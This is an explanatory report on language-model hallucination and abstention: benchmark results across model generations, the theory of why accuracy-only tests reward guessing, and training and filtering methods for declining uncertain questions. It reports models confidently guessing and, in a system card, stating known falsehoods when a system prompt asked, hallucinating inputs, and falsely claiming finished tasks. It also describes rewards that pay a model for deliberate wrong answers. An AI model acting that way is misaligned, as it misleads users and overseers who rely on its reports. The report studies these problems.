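Over 100 questions from the original set, the shop would have lost a net $520 with Gemini 3 Pro and $165 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Argon, it would have gained about $100, even though Argon got fewer questions right than either Gemini model.

On version 1.1, Argon and the later Gemini 4 Carbon both have a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon at high effort and Carbon at medium. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. So at least two Gemini 4 models show this caution, though neither is in the top three for accuracy or net score.

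### Anthropic: from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's models were relatively cautious from the start, as Google's later became. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first AA-Omniscience ranking in November 2025 with a net score of 4.8, and Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate. OpenAI's and xAI's places were due mainly to accuracy. Opus's net score later rose to 14 with Opus 4.6 and 26 with Opus 4.7.

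By June 2026 the source of the lead had changed. Claude Fable 5, a new and more expensive model, scored 40, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mainly to accuracy. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination.

Part of Fable 5's score comes from an older model, Opus 4.8. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, it goes to Opus 4.8 instead, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with this arrangement switched on. Across Artificial Analysis's whole set of tests, about 8% of tasks went to the older model. Most were scientific questions, and some were from AA-Omniscience. The score is therefore a fair guide for customers who use the same arrangement, but it is less useful as a measure of how Fable 5 itself behaves.

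Opus 5, released later that summer, was more inclined to guess. Anthropic states in the model's system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks, that Opus 5 "hallucinates factual claims slightly more than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall". The company also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The Decoder likewise concluded from Artificial Analysis' tests that Opus 5 tends to respond more often when it is uncertain.

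Fable 5.1 repeated the pattern in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Right answers rose by 1.8 per 100 questions, and wrong answers also rose by 1.8, from 22.0 to 23.8. Fable 5.1's better knowledge prevented about 1.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, but its greater tendency to answer added about 3.

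Right and wrong answers rose by the same amount, so the net score did not change. At the shop's costs, though, upgrading from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have raised the loss from $113 to $140 per 100 questions.

Anthropic reports the same result in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which also covers Mythos 5.1. The two products have identical weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, but Fable 5.1 is for general use and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted customers. On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and higher than those of all other Claude models. The finding is about as secure as any in this field, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate it and an outside tester found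 the same thing with different questions, or at least in a separate run.

The same document shows why one closed-book result should not be used to judge a model's honesty in general, because different kinds of dishonesty can change in different directions from one model to the next. In Anthropic's simulated conversations and tasks, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs (refer to material nobody had given it) or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. For an assistant with an order-tracking tool, those failures may matter more than a wrong guess about history. But Mythos 5.1 more often went along with a system prompt that asked it to state something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low.

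Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is very probably a real improvement over Fable 5.1. It has a net score of 67 on version 1.1, while Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the original questions. Most models scored higher on the original questions than on version 1.1, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the 24-point rise.

It is unclear how much of that rise came from declining to answer more often. The hallucination rate fell from 72.6% on the old questions to about 57% on the new ones. This may reflect a return to caution, but it may also reflect a corrected question set, because Argon's rate fell by 11 points between the two versions as well. Separating the two effects would require Fable 5.1's accuracy and hallucination rate on version 1.1.

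### The steps side by side

The original question set has enough data to break the change into parts for five pairs of models. All figures are per 100 questions and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Older and newer model | Right | Wrong | Avoided by knowing more | Avoided by declining more | Same grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 to 59 | 37 to 38 | 2 | −3 | No |
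| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 59 to 63 | 38 to 19 | 3 | 16 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 56 to 55 | 40 to 22 | −1 | 19 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4 Argon | 55 to 50 | 22 to 7.5 | −2 | 16 | No |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 65 to 67 | 22 to 24 | 1 | −3 | Yes |

All three large reductions in wrong answers came almost entirely from declining to answer more often. Differences in knowledge between successive models were small and changed the number of wrong answers by three at most, partly because the models came out within months of each other. The gains in knowledge are larger over a full year. Grok 4 led the ranking in November 2025 with about 40% correct, and Fable 5.1 got 67% on the same set in September 2026. But a model that gets 67% right and guesses at most of the rest still gives about 24 wrong answers in 100, three times as many as Argon.

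Accuracy and guessing also tend to move together. Among the five pairs, only the step from Sol to Astra clearly raised accuracy and reduced guessing. In the others, the model either gained some accuracy and guessed more, or guessed less and lost some accuracy. The steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 (less accurate, fewer guesses), GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 (more accurate, more guesses) and Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 fit the same pattern. Some of this is built into the measurement, since a model that declines more questions loses the answers it would have guessed correctly. But Astra is evidence that the trade-off is not inevitable. When a supplier advertises an improvement in either accuracy or hallucination rate, the buyer should ask what happened to the other.

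### Questions that nobody could answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, and the only uncertainty is whether the model has learned it. But however much a model has learned about phones and chargers, it can't tell a customer whether a charger fits "my phone" without finding out which phone the customer has. Models could get better at recognising gaps in their own knowledge without getting better at recognising when a question leaves out necessary information.

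*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing questions that a model should not answer directly, such as those with a missing detail, a false premise or no known answer. Another model judged whether each reply abstained.

AbstentionBench found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science, which such training concentrates on. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparisons between similar models with and without reasoning training are more durable evidence, and they match what OpenAI saw on PersonQA when o3 replaced o1.

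Having a model reason for longer before it answers, as opposed to training it more in reasoning, seems to have little effect either way. At its high, extra-high and maximum effort settings, Fable 5.2 has accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% on version 1.1, and net scores of 64, 65 and 67. It gives 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at every setting, with a hallucination rate between 57% and 59%. On the original questions, Jackson and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra with a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high. An operator who pays for longer reasoning may get a few more right answers from Fable 5.2, but is unlikely to get more admissions of ignorance.

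### Release date, size or laboratory

Buyers most often rely on release date, but it has been a poor guide to which models guess less. Across eight steps from an older to a newer model by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the tendency to guess fell four times and rose four times, as measured on the original AA-Omniscience questions or in Anthropic's own tests. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol is small enough that a change of grader could explain it.

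Size predicts a model's knowledge much better than its caution. Among models with downloadable weights, whose size is therefore public, Artificial Analysis finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The lowest hallucination rates mostly belong to small models. On the last results page for the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Next were two models from the G9v3 family, at 12% and 13%, one of them with about three billion weights. But larger models sometimes hallucinate less. On version 1.1, Argon and Carbon each had a rate of 4%, compared with 8% for LFM3-1.7B, which is almost certainly much smaller. o4-mini also hallucinated more than the larger o3.

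The laboratory that made a model is the best of the three guides to its behaviour, but only among models of about the same age. Argon and Carbon both have a rate of 4%. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all fell between about 60% and 73% on the original questions. Models that one company trains within a few months of each other probably share much of their training, which would explain why they behave similarly.

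Over a longer period, the developer is not a reliable guide to how cautious a model will be. In November 2025, a buyer who wanted a cautious model would have done well to choose Anthropic and avoid Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. A year later, a buyer following the same rule would have chosen the wrong company. OpenAI's pattern changed in a single release, between Sol and Astra.

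So the shop should compare the accuracy and hallucination rate of the exact model it plans to use with those of its current model, on the same version of the test, and then run its private questions on both. It needs the private questions because the overall figures don't show differences between subjects either, and none of the six subject areas in AA-Omniscience is about kettles. When the test began, models from three different laboratories led in those areas, and Jackson and colleagues advise choosing a model by the demands of the job where knowledge is important.

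## Why models guess and how training can change it

A language model guesses partly because it is first trained to imitate text, including statements of facts it has not learned. Later training often makes this worse by rewarding lucky guesses but not "I don't know". Developers choose these rewards, which would explain how Google's and OpenAI's models could become much more cautious from one release to the next.

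Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang worked out this explanation mathematically in a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025. *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. The later version keeps the main result and adds an experiment on four commercial models.

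### From classifying statements to generating them

A generator has to produce a true statement, while a classifier only has to decide whether a given statement is true. Any generator can be used as a classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. If that classifier makes many mistakes, the generator must make many too.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. They test the classifier on a mixture: half the statements follow the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|. They prove that

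err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them.

For replies to questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.

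The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the classifier accepts that statement, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has assigned them too little probability. Apart from δ, the missing probability must lie on other rejected statements. True ones can account for at most |V|/|E|, so the rest lies on false ones.

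Suppose people ask equally often about the birthdays of 100 people. The model has learned 80 of the dates but was not trained on the other 20, so it spreads its probability for each of those evenly over 365 days. Each question has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", although the training text always gives the date. The classifier accepts the 80 known dates and rejects everything else, because 1/365 is below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore wrongly rejects a fifth of the true statements, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model and the training text both give the accepted statements 80% of their probability, so δ is 0. The bound is 0.2 − 2/364 − 0, or about 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%.

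If the model instead replies "I don't know" to the 20 questions, it makes no errors. The accepted statements now include the 20 abstentions, so they account for all of the model's probability but still only 80% of the training text's. That makes δ 0.2 and lowers the bound to −0.5%, which does not rule out any error rate.

The first stage of training works against this solution. The training text states those 20 birthdays, so a model that answers "I don't know" predicts the text badly. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so this stage tends to shrink δ, though later training can let it grow again. They call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it differs from the mismatch between confidence and accuracy that a tester would check, because a model can decline all 20 questions and still have confidence estimates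 that match its accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many people's birthdays a model's training text leaves out by counting those that appear only once. They use a method devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of further mentions would be of people whose birthday the text does not include. A model that has completed only the first stage of training should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make up a country's capital, because the text repeats capitals many times.

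The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each has one right answer and one wording, and that later questions resemble those in training. The first assumption fits facts about the shop's stock fairly well. A kettle's voltage may appear in a single manual, and nothing about other kettles determines it. A newer model may have been trained on that manual, but giving the assistant the manual is more dependable.

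Rarity does not explain every error. When the OpenAI team asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so counting letters is hard however often a word appears in their training data. Similarly, models often invent book references, even though real ones recur across many websites.

### Tests that favour the guesser

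Later training could teach the model to decline the 20 questions, but most tests reward only accuracy, so declining would lower its score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". Even under WildBench's grading guide, that reply may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

They then tried a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers twice, compares its two answers and declines if they disagree. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the fix. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the fix improved the scores at every penalty they tried, including none. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of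 its two answers instead of declining.)

Stating the rule also helped without the fix. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. The shop could therefore gain from telling its assistant the penalty for a wrong answer, but it could not count on the assistant to judge its own certainty well.

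When the study compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini again, o4-mini was more accurate under the usual instructions, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the question included a note that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

These results are good evidence that accuracy tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that such tests are the main reason models guess, because the experiment did not examine how developers had trained the models.

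### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

The preprint's bound makes errors unavoidable only for a model with a small δ. In the birthday example, the model avoided all errors by declining 20 questions. The bound therefore does not show that a finished assistant must hallucinate, although Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield read the preprint as a proof that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable" (*Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*).

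OpenAI's preprint also summarises proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. A shop can accept the second outcome. Its assistant could give only 500 approved answers and pass every other question to an employee. It would leave out most true statements about the stock, but it would state nothing false as long as the approved answers were right and it matched them to the right questions.

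No system can answer every question correctly. OpenAI points out that some questions have no available answer, no matter how large the model is or how well it searches, so an assistant that must always answer will sometimes be wrong. The proofs don't establish how well a model can pick the questions to decline, so researchers have to measure that in experiments.

### What researchers have found inside models

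A model may have a usable internal signal that it lacks an answer and still give one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal signals, active by default, that lead it to say it doesn't know. When a question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other signals suppress these and the model answers.

Models can hallucinate when this mechanism fails. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model lacks the fact in question. If products work the same way, questions about obscure model numbers from famous kettle brands are risky, and the shop should include some in its private test.

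The "don't know" signal also responds to things other than what the model knows. In an August 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking the model to play a child strengthened the signal for a question the model could normally answer. An internal signal that a problem was hard to solve also strengthened the "don't know" signal.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared two of its scores, one for the most likely token that would begin an answer and one for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

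This comparison correctly ranked an answerable question against an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models did detect that something was missing. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Typically, about 5% of a model's components shaped the decision. Those in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly.

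Strengthening the later components up to a thousandfold did not prevent most of the unsupported answers. A small separate program that read the activity of the whole set of components did better. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself and cut unneeded abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

The two accounts differ on the starting point. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, while in the ten open models the push to answer comes first. The accounts cover different models and questions, so both may be right, but neither yet explains what leads language models in general to answer or decline.

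### How training in reasoning reduces abstention

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the aim is better reasoning, the score often depends only on whether the final answer is right, so declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong answer.

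Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models in this way on competition mathematics, then gave them problems with no solution, such as word problems missing a vital number. In some cases, training cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer only 8% of the unanswerable word problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused none.

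When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the figures rose to 85% and 79%. Qwen also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, though all its training problems were mathematical. Accuracy fell somewhat, for example from 90% to 85% on school-level problems. A fourth model, with only 1.5 billion weights, hardly improved on the mathematics.

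The training taught the models to spot unsolvable problems but not to admit when a solvable one was beyond them, because on solvable problems a wrong answer and "I don't know" both still earned zero. The study's factual questions were also all unanswerable, so the 99% may partly reflect a habit of declining factual questions in general.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same harm from reasoning training in their AbstentionBench tests. They also noticed that models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

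The problem persisted in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions had a much larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept going. A reward that penalised reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

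All these experiments used open models, most of them small, because the large companies do not publish the rewards they use in training. OpenAI's o3 is consistent with their results, since it guessed more than o1. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra also reason before they answer, but both guess less than their predecessors, so the increase in guessing is avoidable.

### Rewarding the model for declining

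The most direct remedy is to score a wrong answer below an abstention. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training method compares each reply with others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn a reward of −1, neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. With the three-valued reward, the abstention earns 0 instead. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In a group with one right answer and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of −1. The model therefore learns to decline questions it tends to get wrong and to answer those it can get right.

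Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*) / 2. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents on the CRAG test.

| Training reward | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
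| Right or wrong only | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the largest difference between the numbers of right and wrong answers. The shop would prefer 0.5, because a wrong answer does it four times as much harm as a right one does good. Even at 0.5, it would lose more from the wrong answers than it gained from the right ones.

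An older method, R-Tuning, takes the questions a model gets wrong, labels them "I don't know", and trains the model to copy those labels. In the TruthRL study, this training taught a model to decline far too many questions. It declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, while TruthRL's model answered 85% of them correctly.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adapts the approach to models that search for information. If the model's estimated chance of answering correctly is p, declining earns a base reward of 1 − p, so the reward is highest for the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts to decline too often.

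That adjustment helps keep a model from learning to decline everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that penalties for errors can cause this under certain conditions. If a model answers nearly every question and loses points on average, training makes it less likely to answer questions in general. Developers usually add a pull back towards the model's original behaviour. But both this pull and the push from the reward are proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. At s = 1% they are about 25 times weaker than at 50%, so the model keeps declining. Meanwhile, its average score rises towards zero, which makes the training appear to be working.

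The size of the penalty can also stop mattering. When a group contains at most one attempted answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes every penalty act like a penalty of one point. A developer who sets the penalty at 4.5 points to get a threshold of 82% then gets 50% instead. Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but in their one run with a 7-billion-weight model, the model later recovered. Their proof does not fully cover ordinary language models, and TruthRL's model still answered three-quarters of its questions, so the collapse is a risk to check for but not a certain outcome.

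### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state how sure it is, leaving the operator to decide which answers to show. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

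A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.01 if it states 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating p as its confidence. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

Some penalties for poorly calibrated confidence would reward a model for being wrong on purpose. With the logarithmic penalty common in forecasting, an answer with an even chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would score 0.

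Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. When rewarded only for right answers, the model got 63.0% right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. A model with that accuracy would have about the same gap if it claimed near certainty every time. RLCR cut the gap to 3 points with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%.

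On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 after RLCR. Even with a gap of 21 points, the shop couldn't show every answer marked "80% sure" and expect four in five to be right. The shop would first have to check calibration on its own questions.

Che and colleagues also recommend training the model to report its confidence and applying a threshold only when the model is in use. An operator can then raise the threshold for questions about refunds and lower it for questions about washing wool, without retraining the model.

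### Deciding outside the model

The confidence estimate doesn't have to come from the model's own reply. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared TruthRL with filters that withhold a model's doubtful answers. They set each filter to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL, so neither method could score better just by declining more questions.

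TruthRL made fewer errors mostly because it had become better at answering. Of the questions it declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those the strongest filter declined. That filter samples several answers and measures how far they agree. Wei and colleagues had attributed TruthRL's gains to the model better recognizing what it does not know. The matched comparison tests that claim better and provides evidence against it.

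Zhang and colleagues then trained a model for accuracy alone and added a filter that reads its internal activity. The filtered model's answers were wrong 1.5 percentage points less often than TruthRL's on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is small, but the filter's threshold can still be adjusted after training. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining barely altered how often it answered in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though the change had a clear effect in Wei and colleagues' own tests. A shop that rents a model over the internet usually cannot read the model's internal activity, but it can sample several answers and compare them.

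Filters can fail on unfamiliar questions too. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. On questions like those in the selector's training data, the system answered 30.9%, compared with 20.2% under a simpler filter, and the share of wrong answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it scored worse than it would have by declining them all. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain in the same study, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against it.

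### Whether users want a model that declines

Developers may not want to use these methods even if they work. Xing argues that users want a confident answer to any question, and that estimating certainty takes more computation than guessing. On this view, companies that make consumer chatbots have little commercial reason to reduce hallucinations.

The amount of computing depends on the method. Answering twice and comparing the results takes three calls to the model instead of one. A model trained like the one in TruthRL needs no extra call, and one trained with RLCR adds some text about its uncertainty to each reply.

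On users' preferences, Kalai and colleagues reply that one model can serve both kinds of user if it adjusts to a stated penalty for wrong answers, guessing in a quiz and declining to answer where errors are harmful. They concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, but an operator can put one in the system prompt.

Xing's argument is also strongest for consumer chatbots, whose makers suffer little when an answer is wrong. The shop is harmed directly by its assistant's wrong answers, and its employees can take the questions the assistant declines. Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon suggests that at least one large developer sees a market for cautious models.

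## Measuring whether answers keep to the supplied documents

A model that admits what it doesn't know can still misreport the documents it receives, so this needs its own test. The tester gives the model a document and a task, splits the answer into claims, and has a judge decide whether the document supports each one. The judge can be a person, a language model or a smaller program trained for the job.

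### Checking an answer claim by claim

A customer asks the shop how to return a coat, and the retrieval system supplies this passage from the policy page: "You can return unworn items within 30 days of delivery. We refund the card you paid with within 10 working days of receiving the item. You can exchange sale items, but we do not refund them."

The assistant's reply makes five claims: the customer can return the coat within 30 days of delivery, the coat must be unworn, the shop will email a prepaid label, the refund will go to the card used for payment, and the shop will issue the refund within 10 working days of receiving the coat.

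| Claim | Supported by the policy? |
|---|---|
| The customer has 30 days from delivery | Yes |
| The coat must be unworn | Yes |
| The shop will email a prepaid label | No |
| The refund goes to the card used for payment | Yes |
| The shop refunds within 10 working days of receiving the coat | Yes |

One of the five claims is unsupported, a rate of 20%. A tester who counted the first two rows as a single claim would get 25% for the same reply, so a comparison between two models should use the same splitting rule for both. Very fine splitting can also hide errors. In "We refused your refund because the coat was worn", the shop's records might support both facts but not the "because", so the tester should check that link as a separate claim.

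The shop does not refund sale items, so if the coat was a sale item, the reply misleads the customer even without the label. The assistant left that rule out, and checking the claims it made will not reveal the omission. The tester has to check separately whether the reply contains what the customer needed.

### Rates per claim and per answer

The coat reply has a per-claim rate of 20%, but it fails when scored as a whole answer. Across many replies, the two ways of counting can differ widely. In ten replies of five claims each, five unsupported claims always give a per-claim rate of 10%, but half the customers receive something invented if those claims are spread over five replies, and only a tenth do if they are all in one.

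Length matters too. If each claim has the same chance u of being unsupported, and errors fall independently, the share of n-claim answers with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

When u is 3%, about 14% of five-claim answers contain an unsupported claim, and about 46% of twenty-claim answers do. A newer model that writes longer replies can therefore have a higher per-answer rate even if its per-claim rate is unchanged. The shop needs the per-answer rate to know how many customers are affected, and the per-claim rate to tell whether an improvement comes from better-supported claims or only from shorter answers.

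The two best-known public tests of grounding both report results per answer.

### Vectara's summaries

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, has run a leaderboard comparing models on summarisation since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and a trained detector called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one unsupported sentence can count the same as a summary with ten.

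In November 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 new ones, because the leading models' scores had become very close. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult, including a manual explaining how a chip's pins set its start-up mode. Models hallucinated more on longer and more complex articles, and rates rose across the board, so figures from before and after the change can't be compared.

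The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, keep the summary within a fifth of the passage's length, and "not infer". It also includes a sentence the model can use to decline. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate beside it. A model that summarised 100 articles and hallucinated in 10 of the summaries would have a rate of 10%. If it had declined ten hard articles, including five of those 10, its rate would have been 5 out of 90, or under 6%. At launch, Vectara's ranking of the top 25 included only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

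Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, led that ranking with a rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, the company's new flagship, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The test used over 7,700 articles, so chance accounts for less than one percentage point either way in any of these figures.

A low rate does not show that a summary is good, though. A model that copied two sentences from each article would add nothing unsupported, even if it always missed the main point. Small models may do well partly because they stay closer to the original wording.

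### The four parts of FACTS

Google's FACTS Benchmark Suite penalises that kind of evasion. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the suite on 9 December 2025, and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts.

The grounding part is the closest to the shop's situation. Hired writers wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including retail. Each request comes with an instruction to use only the document. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every reply. A reply fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or avoids the question, such as answering "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons. The score is the share of replies that pass, averaged over the two judges.

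The search part contains 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer, and gives every model the same search tool. Its grader compares the final answer with a reference answer, so a model could pass by remembering the fact and ignoring what it found. This part therefore tests finding answers more than keeping to sources. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions that five open models all got wrong, although the answers are on Wikipedia.

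In the image part, a reply must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing in the picture or the reference notes. One model correctly described a mural of the alphabet, including the word "hi" in yellow, but failed because it put the artist's name in white letters in the wrong place. Scores on this part would be useful to a shop that asks customers to send photographs of damaged goods. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its replies and covered the essential facts in 60%, while the figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 57% and 68%.

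The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts, and it can rise while grounding gets worse.

| Model | Grounding | Search | Closed-book | Images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
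| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 65.0 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro took first place overall because it was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at search and closed-book questions, but it scored five points lower on grounding. Each model's margin of error is about two points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A shop that switched to the newer model because of its overall score would have gained knowledge it may not need, and its answers would have kept somewhat less closely to its policy page.

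### Older and smaller models against newer flagships

Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an older Google model on both Vectara and FACTS. Because the two benchmarks use different documents, tasks and judges, it is fairly safe to conclude that a newer flagship model can be worse at keeping to supplied documents.

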